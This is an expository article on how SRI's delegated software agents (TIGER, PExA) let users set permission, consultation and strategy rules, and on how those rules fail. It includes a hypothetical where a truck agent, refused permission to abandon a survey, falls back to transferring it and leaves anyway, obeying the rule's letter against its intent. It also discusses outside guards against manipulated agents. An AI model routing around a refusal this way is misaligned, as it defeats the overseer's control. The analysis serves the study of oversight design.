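# Directability and adjustable autonomy in SRI's delegated software assistants

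## Delegation, directability and the SRI assistants

Between 2001 and about 2009, researchers at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, built software agents that a person could steer while they worked. An agent here is a program that pursues goals over time and chooses its own actions. One of these agents was an office assistant that arranged meetings and could be given instructions such as "Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00." Under that instruction, the assistant could schedule a project review for 2:00 without asking if everyone was free then, but it would need the user's permission if the only time that suited everyone was 5:30.

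Handing over the scheduling is delegation, in which the agent carries out a task on the user's behalf within limits she sets. Directability is the agent's ability to accept her instructions, while it runs, about what to do, how to do it and when to ask. For example, the five o'clock rule covers when to ask, and an instruction to avoid moving meetings with a particular colleague covers how to do the task. The early SRI papers call standing instructions of either kind "guidance" and the user a "human supervisor"; later papers tend to use "advice" for the instructions.

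How much a user hands over varies a good deal. Falcone and Castelfranchi set out a theory of this in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, two years before the first SRI agents. In their account, one party delegates to another when it wants the other to perform an action and builds that action into its own plan. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the other party only executes it. In open delegation, the client specifies little more than a result, and the other party has to find a plan, choose between alternatives and sometimes judge when to act. They call the decisions handed over in this way "discretion." The request "Set up a project review" is open delegation, and the assistant has discretion over the day, the hour and the order in which it contacts people.

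Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that an agent that can plan and choose is less passively obedient, and the result is more likely to differ from what the client had in mind. The user could remove that risk by specifying everything, but then she might as well do the scheduling herself. The five o'clock rule addresses the risk with less effort by returning one decision to her and leaving the rest of the task open.

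Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, reach the same conclusion by comparing the user to a manager. A good manager assigns tasks, gives directions so that the work is done to her liking, monitors progress, and occasionally interrupts to give advice or resolve a problem. They thought research on agents had mostly neglected this kind of supervision. Most existing frameworks either ran fully automatically, with no way for the user to intervene, or needed her involvement at every step.

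The gap mattered because Myers and Morley had in mind long sessions with many tasks, some only partly defined at the start, in surroundings that change unpredictably. Nobody can specify the solution to such a task in advance, and initial directions become outdated, so the user has to be able to add and change guidance as the work goes on. To do this, she has to know how the work is going. They therefore paired guidance with adjustable reporting, which lets her choose which events the agents report, how often and in how much detail. Falcone and Castelfranchi had noted that a client can keep the job of checking the work, give it to the agent or a third party, or drop it. The SRI design leaves it with the user, who relies largely on what the agents report.

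Myers and Morley set human-computer interaction aside from the start, calling it important but outside their scope. They focused on the languages in which a user could state guidance and the mechanisms that made agents follow it. This left aside the question of whether a busy person would write the right rules or remember which ones she had written.

### The BDI agent

Specifying which decisions a user might keep requires an account of the decisions an agent makes. SRI took its account from the belief, desire and intention (BDI) model. Rao and Georgeff (1995) had described a practical interpreter for BDI agents, along with an air-traffic management system, OASIS, then under test at Sydney airport. In this model, a belief is just something the agent takes to be true, such as that its truck is free. A desire is something it is to achieve, such as a survey of a damaged bridge. An intention is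 a course of action it has committed to and is now carrying out.

The agent's plan library stores recipes, called plans, for the things it can do. Myers and Morley (2002) describe the parts of a plan in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*. The cue is the stimulus, either a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs, that prompts the agent to consider the plan. The preconditions are facts that must hold before the agent may use the plan. The body lists the actions to perform and the further goals to achieve. Most plans also contain variables, such as a start point and a destination, which the agent must fill in for each case. A plan is relevant if its cue matches the current goal or event, and applicable if its preconditions also hold.

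In one example, each agent in a simulated disaster-relief team controls one truck or helicopter and works on one task at a time. The arrival of a new task is the cue for three plans.

| Plan | Precondition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | Its vehicle is available | Marks the vehicle as in use and starts the task |
| Delay-Response | Its vehicle is not available | Records the task as pending |
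| Ignore-Response | None | Records that it will not do the task |

When a task reaches an agent with a free truck, all three plans are relevant, but only the first and third are applicable. If the truck is already out on a job, the second and third are applicable. Ignore-Response has no precondition, so it is always applicable. Even with this small library, the agent therefore always has two applicable plans, and something outside the plans has to determine which one it uses.

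The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, works in a continuous sense-decide-act loop. At the start of each cycle, it collects new goals and changes in the agent's beliefs. It searches the library for plans that apply to them, selects some and turns them into intentions. It then performs a limited number of steps on each current intention before starting the next cycle. Because of this limit, the agent keeps checking for new goals and changed beliefs while it carries out a long plan. The limit also lets the user steer the agent, since a rule added in the middle of a job can still affect the next choice.

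Myers and Morley identify three classes of decision in this loop. The agent decides whether to respond to a new goal or event, which plan to use when several are applicable, and how to fill in the plan's variables. For example, if a colleague asks to move a meeting, the assistant must first decide whether to deal with the request. If it does, it can agree, decline or propose another time. If it proposes another time, it must pick one.

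Even an agent that has all the facts may have to choose between plans, because two plans can have the same cue and preconditions but work differently. Myers and Morley give the example of two route-finding plans, one that finds the best route slowly and one that finds a passable route fast. The first two classes in the list can overlap. In the disaster-relief system, ignoring a task is itself a plan, so deciding whether to respond becomes a choice among plans. This is convenient for the user because rules about choosing plans then also cover cases in which an agent would otherwise silently do nothing.

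### Autonomy and two assumptions

Myers and Morley define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it may make these three classes of decision on its own initiative. Autonomy in this sense depends on what the agent is permitted to do, not on its skill. When a user adds the five o'clock rule, the office assistant has slightly less autonomy but is just as good at scheduling. Autonomy is also not a single setting, because the user can hold back one narrow class of decisions and leave nearly everything else to the agent.

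Under adjustable autonomy, the agent's share of the decisions can change while it runs. Myers and Morley tie the adjustment to the stakes. A person may be content to leave routine work entirely to the agent, but may want more control where a mistake could do serious harm. In their framework, only the person can adjust the agent's autonomy, by stating rules about when it must ask, which decisions it must pass to her and which methods it should prefer. Falcone and Castelfranchi had taken a broader view, in which an agent may also widen or narrow its own remit.

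The SRI scheme rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent can do the whole task without relying on the user's knowledge, because its plan library covers everything the task requires. The user's guidance therefore serves to fit the agent's behaviour to her preferences. Myers and Morley expect it to improve the results as well, because few plan libraries can match a person's experience and breadth of knowledge.

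Myers and Morley's claim that the library is complete is in slight tension with their claim that people most need to direct agents in domains too complex for anyone to spell out the right behaviour for every eventuality. The two claims are consistent if the library holds some way of doing each task, but not always the best way for the circumstances. The user then contributes by knowing which of the available ways suits the situation. Guidance of this kind can rank or remove options, but it cannot add one that the library lacks. Myers and Morley considered letting users define new behaviours for a running agent and saw the attraction, but warned that it would need careful control, since a user might create an incorrect or dangerous capability.

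The user also may not know better than the agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected agents to be most useful where the client lacks up-to-date local information, expertise, or the speed to react. If they are right, some guidance will replace a good choice by the agent with a worse one by the user. This worry applies to a rule about which roads the trucks should take, but not to the five o'clock rule, because the user knows best how she wants to spend her evenings.

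The second assumption is a permissive default, under which the agent may act alone unless a rule restricts it. Myers and Morley adopt it because they are interested in settings where agents need a lot of autonomy. If the agent instead had to ask unless a rule let it proceed, users would start with the step-by-step supervision they were trying to escape.

But under a permissive default, the agent goes ahead whenever no rule applies, even if the user would have objected. The user who wrote the five o'clock rule was presumably protecting her time at home, yet the assistant may still book a meeting at seven in the morning. It may also cancel an evening meeting that she had approved, since cancelling is not scheduling. Whether a meeting from half past four to six counts as "after 5:00" depends on how the system translates her sentence into conditions it can test. She controls only the cases she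 foresaw when she wrote the rules.

The office assistant did not strictly follow either assumption. Its developers built points into its stored procedures where it had to ask the user for input, so some of its questions came from them rather than from rules the user had set. It also included a tool that let her change or add a procedure by typing a short instruction.

### From advisable planners to PExA

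The idea of steering a program by advice is older than these agents. In 1996 it was applied to planners, programs that take a description of a domain and a set of goals and work out a sequence of actions. Myers (1996), in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, complained that planners ran as black boxes and gave users very little influence over the resulting plans. Her remedy was an "Advisable Planner", which let users state constraints, in terms meaningful to them, on both the finished plan and the choices the planner made in producing it. Myers (1996), in *Advisable Planning Systems*, gives the broader aim as making planning technology more accessible and easier to use.

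Myers's 1996 work supplied a formal language for advice and an algorithm that was sound and complete, meaning that the plans it produces satisfy the advice and that it will find such a plan if one exists. A planner can guarantee this because it searches through whole plans before anyone acts on them.

In *Human Directability of Agents*, Myers and Morley (2001) moved SRI's instructions from planning to execution, with policies through which a human supervisor influences agents as they work. A working agent picks its next plan with only a limited view of what will follow, so the earlier guarantee does not carry over, and two sensible instructions can clash several steps later. The framework, TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), ran on the Procedural Reasoning System, an older BDI system.

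The testbed for TRAC was TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), the source of the truck and helicopter examples. TIGER simulated relief work after a major hurricane in Central America. Its agents surveyed roads and bridges, found out what food, water, shelter or medical help a town needed, and interrupted these tasks to respond to emergencies. A coordinator agent matched tasks to free vehicles and acted as an intermediary between the vehicles' agents and the user. Myers and Morley thought the setting was a good test of directability because a commander could not manage every vehicle, but using the vehicles well still required human supervision. The first version handled guidance only for individual agents, leaving instructions to the whole group, such as keeping two trucks within fifteen miles of headquarters, for future work.

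SPARK, the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit, followed in 2004. In *The SPARK Agent Framework*, Morley and Myers (2004) describe it as a new BDI framework that combines a precise formal semantics with features for building large applications. Semantics of this kind let a program check or repair its own procedures. SPARK was designed to support user advice, and it was already in use as the basis of a personal assistant for an office manager.

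That assistant was part of CALO, a far larger project that SRI led within a programme on learning assistants at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for the first phase of SRI's five-year contract to develop software that would learn by working with its users and taking their advice. Twenty other institutions were subcontractors. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) lists CALO's three jobs as managing information about people and projects, making sense of meetings, and learning and automating routine tasks. SRI later drew on the work to create Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010.

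Within CALO, the Project Execution Assistant (PExA) handled delegated work. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) provided the model of delegation for such an assistant, and allowed for users who delegate conflicting or impossible tasks. PExA managed its user's tasks and time, using SPARK for the tasks, and it accepted the five o'clock rule. SRI delivered a version to the CALO project in 2006 and published a description in 2007. That version made real calendar changes and sent real e-mails, but only simulated purchases and conference registrations. SRI planned to try it first on its own research team.

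## Permission and consultation requirements

The five o'clock rule is a permission requirement, which names a class of actions that the agent may take only after the user approves. Myers and Morley give a similar rule for the disaster-relief vehicles: "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3." Every task in TIGER has a priority from 0 to 10, so a truck may drop a minor survey without asking but needs permission to drop an important one.

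A consultation requirement names a class of decisions that the agent must pass to the user. One of Myers and Morley's examples is "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases." A staging base is a temporary forward site where a relief team assembles its vehicles and supplies.

A permission requirement means the user approves or refuses a choice the agent has made, while a consultation requirement means she makes the choice herself. Suppose a staging base could go at an airfield, a school or a football ground, and the user prefers the school. If the agent needs permission, it might propose the airfield, and she would have to refuse and wait for the next proposal. If the agent has to consult her, she can name the school at once.

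Consultation does not let her stop the agent from setting up a base, because the agent has already decided to do so and asks her only where to put it. She needs a permission requirement if she wants a say in whether the base goes ahead. Permission also takes less of her attention when the agent's proposals are usually good, since approving one site is quicker than comparing three. Consultation is more useful when she has information the agent lacks, such as that the airfield floods.

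### Features, roles and contexts

To follow either kind of rule, an agent has to recognise the actions or decisions the rule covers. The plan library alone is not enough for this, because programmers choose the names of plans and variables, and a user is unlikely to know which plans involve abandoning a survey. Myers and Morley therefore add a layer of descriptions, called a metatheory, on top of the library. Its main elements are features and roles.

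A feature is an attribute that distinguishes a plan from other plans for the same task. One of the two route-finding plans mentioned earlier might have the features Optimal and Slow, and the other Heuristic and Fast. A role is the capacity in which a plan uses an object. If a route-finding plan has variables named location.1 and location.2, its developers can label one Start and the other Destination. The user can then refer to the destination without knowing the variable's name, and a single rule can cover many plans.

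An activity specification uses features and roles to describe a class of actions. In their 2002 paper on conflicting guidance, Myers and Morley define it as a tuple with four parts:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

Here F⁺ is the set of features a plan must have, and F⁻ is the set it must lack. R is the set of roles it must include, and φ is a logical formula that the objects in those roles must satisfy. Their example is:

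⟨{Survey}, {Heuristic}, {Start, Destination}, sector(Start) = sector(Destination)⟩

This description covers plans that have the feature Survey, lack the feature Heuristic (a rule-of-thumb method), have variables for the start and destination roles, and start and end in the same sector.

The agent can test the formula only after it has filled in the relevant variables. For instance, when the office assistant takes up the goal of scheduling a project review, it cannot yet determine whether the five o'clock rule applies. It has to check the rule after it has selected a possible time and before it books the meeting.

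The agent context limits the situations in which a rule applies. A plan's preconditions generally concern only the state of the world, but an agent context can also refer to the agent's goals and to what it is already doing. Myers and Morley write it as a tuple with three parts:

κ = ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩

Φ contains formulas about the world, which the agent tests against its beliefs. Δ contains descriptions of goals, and A contains activity specifications for plans the agent is already carrying out. Goals have features and roles too, so a rule can, for example, apply only when the agent's goal is to communicate with the commander.

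An agent often has several goals at once, some of which arise from others. Myers and Morley therefore let a rule refer to goals at three scopes. The current goal is the one for which the agent is choosing a plan. The local goals are the current goal and those from which it arose. The global goals are all the agent's goals.

A permission requirement combines an agent context with an activity specification. Whenever the agent's state matches the context, the agent needs approval for any action that matches the specification. A consultation requirement combines an agent context with a role. Whenever the agent's state matches the context, the user chooses the value of any variable that has that role.

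This definition of consultation is narrower than Myers and Morley's informal account, which includes the example "Consult when determining a response to survey task failure." In that example, the user wants to choose between plans, such as trying again or sending a helicopter. But a role stands for a variable inside a plan, so a rule about a role takes effect only after the agent has picked the plan. The closest substitute in the formal language is a permission requirement covering every response to a failed survey, but the user would then get the options one at a time, in the agent's order.

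### Two rules translated

Myers and Morley translate one permission rule and one consultation rule into this language. The permission rule is "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager," who is one of the people who can request information from the team. The consultation rule is "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases."

| Part of the rule | Abandoning a survey | Choosing a staging base |
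|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Permission requirement | Consultation requirement |
| Agent context | Goal: to carry out a survey request from the Ops Manager | Belief: the agent is in radio contact |
| What the rule covers | Plans with the feature Abandon, where the current task is a survey | The value of any variable with the role Staging-Base |

In the notation of the 2002 paper, the activity specification for the first rule is:

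⟨{Abandon}, ∅, {Current-Task}, task-type(Current-Task) = SURVEY⟩

The empty set means that the rule does not exclude any plan because of its features. The rule also does not restrict the variables for the survey's location and priority in the agent context's goal, so it applies to the Ops Manager's surveys at any location and priority.

The translation mentions the Ops Manager in the goal rather than in the task description, probably because none of the task properties that Myers and Morley list (location, priority, type, deadline and status) identifies who requested the task. This matters when an emergency interrupts a survey, because in the 2001 framework the goal in a permission requirement is the agent's motivation for the action. If a truck considers abandoning the Ops Manager's survey to help injured people, its motivation is the emergency, not the survey request. Under a strict reading,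 the rule would not apply, although the user would surely expect it to.

The scopes in the 2002 paper can avoid this problem. If the rule refers to the truck's global goals, it applies whenever the truck has a survey goal from the Ops Manager, whatever prompted it to abandon the task. But if one of the Ops Manager's surveys is waiting in the truck's queue, the truck might also ask before abandoning someone else's survey. That question would be unnecessary, but it would do less harm than dropping the Ops Manager's survey without asking.

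The staging-base rule has a simpler structure because it places no conditions on the agent's goals or current activities. Its only condition is radio contact, which the agent needs to reach the user anyway. Myers and Morley introduce this translation as a "permission requirement", apparently by mistake, since it follows their definition of a consultation requirement.

### How an agent asks and falls back

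TIGER enforces permission requirements through metalevel plans, which control how the agent selects and carries out its other plans. Myers and Morley describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. The agent finds the plans that are applicable to a new goal or event.
2. It ranks them according to its current control policies.
3. It checks the highest-ranked plan against the permission requirements. If no requirement matches, it goes ahead with the plan.
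4. If a requirement matches, it asks the user and goes ahead only if she approves.
5. If she refuses, it moves to the next plan in the ranking and repeats the check. It continues until it finds a plan it may use or has none left.

For example, suppose a truck is surveying a bridge when a medical emergency occurs. Its plans, from highest to lowest ranked, are to abandon the survey and respond, to postpone the survey and respond, and to ignore the emergency. If the user requires permission only for abandoning a survey, the truck asks her before following the first plan. If she refuses, it postpones the survey and responds without asking again, because no rule covers postponing.

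The agent ranks the plans before checking them, so it avoids asking about plans it would not have used. In the example, the user gets one question instead of three. She would still get only one if she had restricted all three plans and approved the first.

But she has to answer without knowing what will happen if she refuses. The truck's second plan might have been to ignore the emergency, so refusing could protect the survey at the expense of injured people. The agent has already ranked its plans by this point and could tell her which one comes next and whether it would need her permission, but the published procedure does not include this step.

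If the user refuses every plan, the agent does not respond to the event at all. This is unlikely with the three-plan library in the previous section, because the agent can fall back on Ignore-Response unless she has restricted that too. In both cases, the agent does nothing about the emergency. A permission requirement can only block actions, so to make the agent do something, the user needs a strategy preference, which recommends or rules out ways of doing a task.

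Myers and Morley say that rules for adjustable autonomy cannot conflict with one another. If two permission requirements cover the same action, the agent needs permission for it. Neither rule obliges the agent to act, so it can always obey both. Strategy preferences can conflict, however, because one may recommend a plan that another rules out.

The 2001 version of TIGER implemented permission requirements for the agents that carry out tasks. The requirements covered task management, meaning decisions about which tasks an agent takes on, delays or gives up. They did not cover the choice of a staging base.

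There is less evidence that SRI implemented consultation requirements. The abstract of *Human Directability of Agents*, also by Myers and Morley, reports that SRI implemented its framework for directing agents, but does not mention consultation separately. The 2002 paper reports an implementation for resolving conflicts between strategy preferences and has no example of a consultation requirement. PExA accepted permission requirements such as the five o'clock rule. It also asked for input at fixed points, which resembles consultation, but its developers chose those points, not the user.

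### When a refusal has little effect

The fallback procedure can undo the effect of a refusal. Myers and Morley do not discuss the following hypothetical case, but it uses only their procedure and TIGER's features.

TIGER describes its task-management plans with six features: Ignore, Register, Adopt, Abandon, Postpone and Transfer. Register means creating a new task to deal with an event, and Transfer means giving the current task back to the coordinator agent. A plan can have more than one of these features, for example if it abandons one task and adopts another.

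Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge for the Ops Manager, and the user has required it to ask before abandoning any survey for him. When an emergency occurs, the truck asks to abandon the survey so it can respond. The user refuses because an engineering crew is waiting for the results. The truck's next-ranked plan is to transfer the survey to the coordinator and respond to the emergency. This plan has the features Transfer and Adopt but not Abandon, so no permission requirement matches it, and the truck leaves the bridge without asking again.

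The truck has followed the rule exactly. The two plans do differ, because the coordinator can give a transferred survey to another vehicle, whereas an abandoned one is dropped. But Myers and Morley note that demand for TIGER's services generally exceeds what its agents can supply, so a transferred survey could wait a long time, leaving the crew at the bridge no better off than if the user had approved the first plan.

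This outcome is likely whenever several plans serve the same purpose. If the agent ranks plans highly because they free the truck for the emergency, the plan just below the refused one will probably free the truck too. The refusal removes only that plan from the ranking. The agent does not learn why she refused, so it cannot take her reason into account.

The user could add permission requirements for transferring and postponing. She would need a separate rule for each, because a plan matches an activity specification only if it has all the required features. A rule that listed both Abandon and Transfer would cover only plans that did both. She would also have to think of every way a truck might leave a survey unfinished.

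The developers could make this easier by giving all such plans a common feature, perhaps called Stops-Current-Task. A single rule could then cover abandoning, transferring and postponing. The developers, who know the plan library, would have to anticipate the alternatives instead of the user, which seems better. This still depends on the developers having seen that these plans are alike in the way that matters to the user.

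Another remedy is to let the user say more than yes or no. The truck could ask whether she objects to abandoning the survey or to leaving the bridge at all, then rule out any remaining plans that do what she objects to. Myers and Morley suggested a related idea as future work, in which an agent might start a dialogue with the user when following her guidance would interfere with its goals. Consultation requirements, as defined, cannot cover the choice of plan. One that did would also help, since the user would see the option of transferring the survey before she decided.

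### Wrong beliefs, missing features and absent users

An agent decides whether a rule applies by checking its own beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, if the agent wrongly believes the radio is not working, it does not apply the staging-base rule and chooses a site by itself. The user does not find out that it should have consulted her unless she sees the choice in a report.

In the semantics that Myers and Morley give for strategy preferences, an agent trivially satisfies any rule whose context does not match its situation. If the same is true of permission and consultation requirements, as seems natural, even a complete record of the agent's violations would not include this case.

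The opposite error is less dangerous under a permissive default and easier to notice. If the agent wrongly believes it is in radio contact, it sends a question that nobody receives, and the work stalls. The user can reduce the risk of the more dangerous error by including fewer conditions. Without the phrase about radio contact, the staging-base rule would apply whatever the agent believed about its radio.

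The rules also depend on developers giving every plan the correct features. If a plan drops the current task but lacks the feature Abandon, a permission requirement for abandoning does not cover it. A missing feature can also cause unnecessary questions. If the user wants to approve all surveys except heuristic ones, the agent will ask about a heuristic survey plan that lacks the feature Heuristic. The user will notice the extra question and can report the error, but she has no such cue when a missing feature causes the agent to skip a question.

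Even correct descriptions can vary between versions of a system. In the simplified library that Myers and Morley use in 2002, the plan that ends a vehicle's current task has the feature DropCurrent. A rule written for the feature Abandon would not match any plan in that library, even though one of its plans abandons a task. Whoever changed the features would also have to update the user's rules or warn her that they no longer worked.

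TIGER's developers had a manageable job because it involved six features and a small set of task-management plans. In the 2002 version, when an agent combined existing plans into a new one, the new plan had all the features of its parts, so a permission requirement that covered one part would cover the whole plan.

The problem is harder in an assistant such as PExA, where users could add procedures themselves. They might not know which features a new procedure needed, or that their existing rules depended on them. The formal semantics that Morley and Myers gave SPARK might have helped, because a validation program could in principle flag a procedure that ended a task but lacked the corresponding feature. The program would need a formal definition of ending a task, and such definitions are harder to write for features like Heuristic, which describe a plan's method rather than its effects.

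Finally, the user may not be there to answer. The procedure in the 2001 paper has no time limit or default answer, so a plan that needs permission has to wait until she responds. Waiting may be acceptable for a meeting next month, but not for a medical emergency. Current products still use this arrangement. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, for example, include a setting called "always_ask" that pauses the agent's session until the user approves the action.

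A time limit would help only if the system also had a sensible default for when the user doesn't respond. If the agent treats silence as approval, an absent user loses the control the rule was meant to give her, but if it treats silence as refusal, it falls back to its next plan, which may be to ignore the emergency. The right default depends on how much harm delay or error would do in each case, and later researchers built agents that tried to weigh these harms themselves.

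In Myers and Morley's framework, the user can plan for some absences through the agent context. The phrase "when in radio contact" lets the agent choose a staging base alone when it cannot reach her. But if the agent wrongly believes the radio is down, it will not consult her even when it could. For a staging base that a crew can easily move, she might accept an occasional wrong choice to avoid delay. For a decision that is hard to reverse, she would do better to leave the condition out and let the work wait.

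### Fixed levels of autonomy

An alternative to writing rules is to choose from a fixed set of autonomy levels. Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels range from a person making every decision to a computer making every decision and informing the person only if it decides to.

Consultation roughly matches level two on this scale, where the computer works out the options and leaves the choice to the person. Permission roughly matches level five, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. TIGER had no equivalent of level six, where the computer announces its choice and gives the person time to stop it. This keeps work from stalling when she is away, but it also means the action goes ahead without her approval.

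A level describes the relationship between the person and the machine, but not which tasks it covers. If the user set a truck to level five for all its work, she would have to approve every routine action along with the few she cared about. The permission requirement for abandoning surveys in effect applies level five to one class of actions. The truck can do everything else alone, and her reporting settings determine how much she hears about it.

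Bonasso's robot architecture, 3T, also used levels of control. Its software had three layers, which handled planning, task sequencing and basic skills such as grasping. Its developers described a range from a robot working on its own to teleoperation, in which a person controlled every movement. In between, a person could supervise the robot's tasks or guide it through them while it handled details such as avoiding obstacles. The developers were mainly interested in traded control, in which the robot does routine work and hands over to a person for the parts it cannot manage.

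Myers and Morley cite Bonasso's levels of autonomy as an example of authority models that are "generally static", whereas their own rules can vary throughout a session. This is somewhat unfair to 3T, whose operators could change the level of autonomy while the controller was running. Myers and Morley's argument about expressiveness is stronger, because 3T's operators could not use a level to distinguish, for example, between abandoning an Ops Manager's survey and abandoning anyone else's.

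Autonomy levels are simpler than permission requirements. An operator knows that a robot under teleoperation will not move by itself, but a user with twenty permission requirements, each with its own context, may find it much harder to predict whether her agent will ask before its next action. Levels are also easier to teach, and a team can agree on one quickly in an emergency. They may be enough for a single machine with a few modes of operation. But TIGER's users had many vehicles doing different tasks at once, and a single level for each vehicle would have forced them to choose between too many questions and too few.

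Fixed levels are still in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels for current AI systems and treats the choice of level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Myers and Morley also separated autonomy from capability, but they let the user decide how much autonomy to give the agent while it was running.

### Enforcing rules from outside the agent

TIGER's agents enforced the user's rules on themselves. The metalevel plans that checked for permission ran in the same interpreter as the plans they controlled. KAoS, a policy system that Bradshaw and colleagues developed over the same period, instead placed enforcement in separate software between an agent and the actions it tried to take.

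KAoS had two main types of policy. An authorisation policy permitted or forbade a class of actions, and an obligation policy required an action in certain circumstances or waived such a requirement. An administrator defined the classes of actions and agents in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a computer can reason about. When an agent tried to do something covered by a policy, a program called a guard checked the request and allowed or blocked it. The administrator could also choose whether agents in a given group could do anything not forbidden or only what a policy allowed, whereas TIGER always let agents do anything not forbidden.

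The main argument for this design is that it does not rely on the agent to behave correctly. An agent might contain a programming error, or a hostile party might have written it. If the agent enforces its own rules, the fault that leads it to take a forbidden action may also lead it to skip the check. A separate guard can still block the action. It can also apply one policy to agents from different developers without requiring each developer to build the same enforcement mechanism.

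A guard could also help with the bridge survey. Suppose it has access to the truck's location and a policy against leaving a survey site before the survey is complete. It could stop the truck whether the agent had chosen to abandon, postpone or transfer the task, because all three involve driving away. The policy would work regardless of how developers had described the agent's plans, but false beliefs would still be a problem because the guard would need correct information about the truck and the survey.

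The argument for enforcing permission requirements inside the agent is that more information is available there. TIGER's interpreter had access to an agent's goals, current activities and ranked alternatives, so it could apply a rule about surveys for the Ops Manager and, after a refusal, move straight to another plan. An outside guard that receives only a request to move the truck has no information about the reason for the move or what else the agent could do. It can block the request, but the agent must then work out how to recover, possibly halfway through a plan.

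Consultation is particularly difficult to enforce from outside the agent, because an agent that asks to set up a staging base at the airfield has already chosen the site. A guard could turn the decision into a permission request, but it could not offer the user the school and the football ground as alternatives unless the agent told it about them. A guard may also miss omissions, since a truck that ignores an emergency may make no request to check. An obligation policy could require the truck to respond, but the guard would need another way to find out about the emergency and whether the truck had acted.

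Enforcement inside the agent was reasonable for TIGER. Myers and Morley assumed that its agents were cooperative and that any apparent refusal to cooperate came from differences in information, not conflicting interests. SRI also built both the agents and the mechanism for controlling them, so it did not have to accommodate other developers' software. Those assumptions are harder to make about current AI agents, which attackers can manipulate through the material they read. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore returns to monitoring at the point of action. The user writes a policy in Datalog, a logic programming language, and the system checks the agent's actions against it before they take effect.

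## Strategy preferences and conflicting instructions

Users state strategy preferences to tell an agent how to do its work. A user might ask the agent to try relief organisations for information before it sends a truck to a town, which guides its choice between plans. She might also reserve helicopters for surveys of places that trucks cannot reach for more than a week, which limits the values the agent can give a plan's vehicle variable. The office assistant accepted similar advice, such as "Avoid rescheduling meetings with Bill."

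Permission and consultation requirements return a decision to the user, whereas a strategy preference influences the decision but leaves the agent to make it. This saves the user time, but when two preferences conflict, the agent has to resolve the conflict itself.

Programmers could instead put the plans in a fixed order of preference when they write the library. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues object that this leaves the reasons for the order implicit, which makes it hard to trace why the agent made a choice. They also object that nobody can change the preferences without changing the procedures. A user who cannot edit the library needs explicit rules anyway.

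### Preferences as a filter

Myers and Morley define a strategy preference as a pair:

⟨κ, α⟩

Here κ is an agent context and α is an activity specification, as in a permission requirement, but α now describes the plans the agent should use whenever its state matches the context. The 2001 version of TIGER also labelled each preference "should" or "should-not". The 2002 definition has no such label, but the user can rule out a plan by specifying that plans must lack one of its features.

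The main example is the rule "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people." Its context is that the agent's current goal is to respond to a medical task that affects more than five people. Its activity specification requires only the feature Adopt. Immediate-Response has that feature, Delay-Response has both Adopt and Delay, and Ignore-Response has only Ignore.

The agent applies the rule as a filter. It finds the applicable plans, removes any that violate a rule whose context matches, and chooses from the rest. Suppose a bus crash injures eight people and a truck is free. Both Immediate-Response and Ignore-Response are applicable, but the filter removes Ignore-Response, so the agent sends the truck. If the crash had injured four people, the rule would not have applied and the agent could have chosen either plan.

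If the truck is busy, Delay-Response and Ignore-Response are applicable. The filter again removes Ignore-Response, so the agent records the crash as pending and deals with it after its current job. This satisfies the rule because Adopt covers starting later as well as now. The user probably wanted help to arrive sooner, but she would have to exclude plans with the feature Delay to get that.

### When the filter leaves nothing

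Myers and Morley illustrate where the filter fails with a case in which every vehicle is busy. The two plans for adopting the emergency, Immediate-Response and Delay-Response, both need a free vehicle, so neither is applicable. Only Ignore-Response is applicable, and the filter removes it, which leaves the agent without a plan.

This premise contradicts their own definition of Delay-Response, whose precondition is that the vehicle is not available. Under that definition, a busy truck can still record the crash as pending. But the problem returns if the user's rule is changed slightly to require Adopt and exclude Delay, because the filter then removes both of the busy truck's applicable plans.

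| Situation | Applicable plans | Plans left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle free | Immediate-Response, Ignore-Response | Immediate-Response |
| Vehicle busy, Delay-Response as defined | Delay-Response, Ignore-Response | Delay-Response |
| Vehicle busy, Delay-Response assumed to need a free vehicle | Ignore-Response | None |
| Vehicle busy, Delay-Response as defined, rule also excludes Delay | Delay-Response, Ignore-Response | None |

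Under the filter semantics, an agent satisfies a rule as long as it does not select a plan that violates the rule, so an agent with no plan left has technically obeyed the user. The truck continues its survey while eight injured people wait, yet it counts as having complied with the instruction to help them. This is arguably worse than Ignore-Response, which at least records that the agent will not do the task.

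Myers and Morley use the term "situated guidance conflict" for a case in which the user's guidance favours a plan that fits the goal, but one of the plan's preconditions does not hold. The conflict is situated because it depends on the agent's state when the rule applies. Sometimes the agent can make the precondition true, for example by freeing its vehicle. If the plan needs good weather, the agent can only wait or do something else.

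### Conflicts between rules

Rules can also conflict with each other. In a direct conflict, they make incompatible recommendations for the same decision. The simplest case is one rule in favour of a plan and another against it. Two rules also conflict if they recommend different plans and the agent may use only one, or if they give the same variable different values, for example if one puts the staging base at the school and the other puts it at the airfield.

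A user can easily write conflicting rules without noticing. Suppose she tells the trucks to respond to large medical emergencies, and later tells them to ignore new tasks while they are surveying for the Ops Manager. Both rules are sensible, and they conflict only when a large medical emergency occurs during one of those surveys. The filter then removes every plan, because the emergency rule excludes ignoring the task and the survey rule excludes every other response.

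Myers and Morley have the agent deal with such a conflict when it arises. They contrast this with Lupu and Sloman's policy language, which checks for conflicts when someone defines the policies. An early check would let the user fix her rules while she has time to think, before an emergency. But it might also bother her with many pairs of rules that could conflict in principle but never do.

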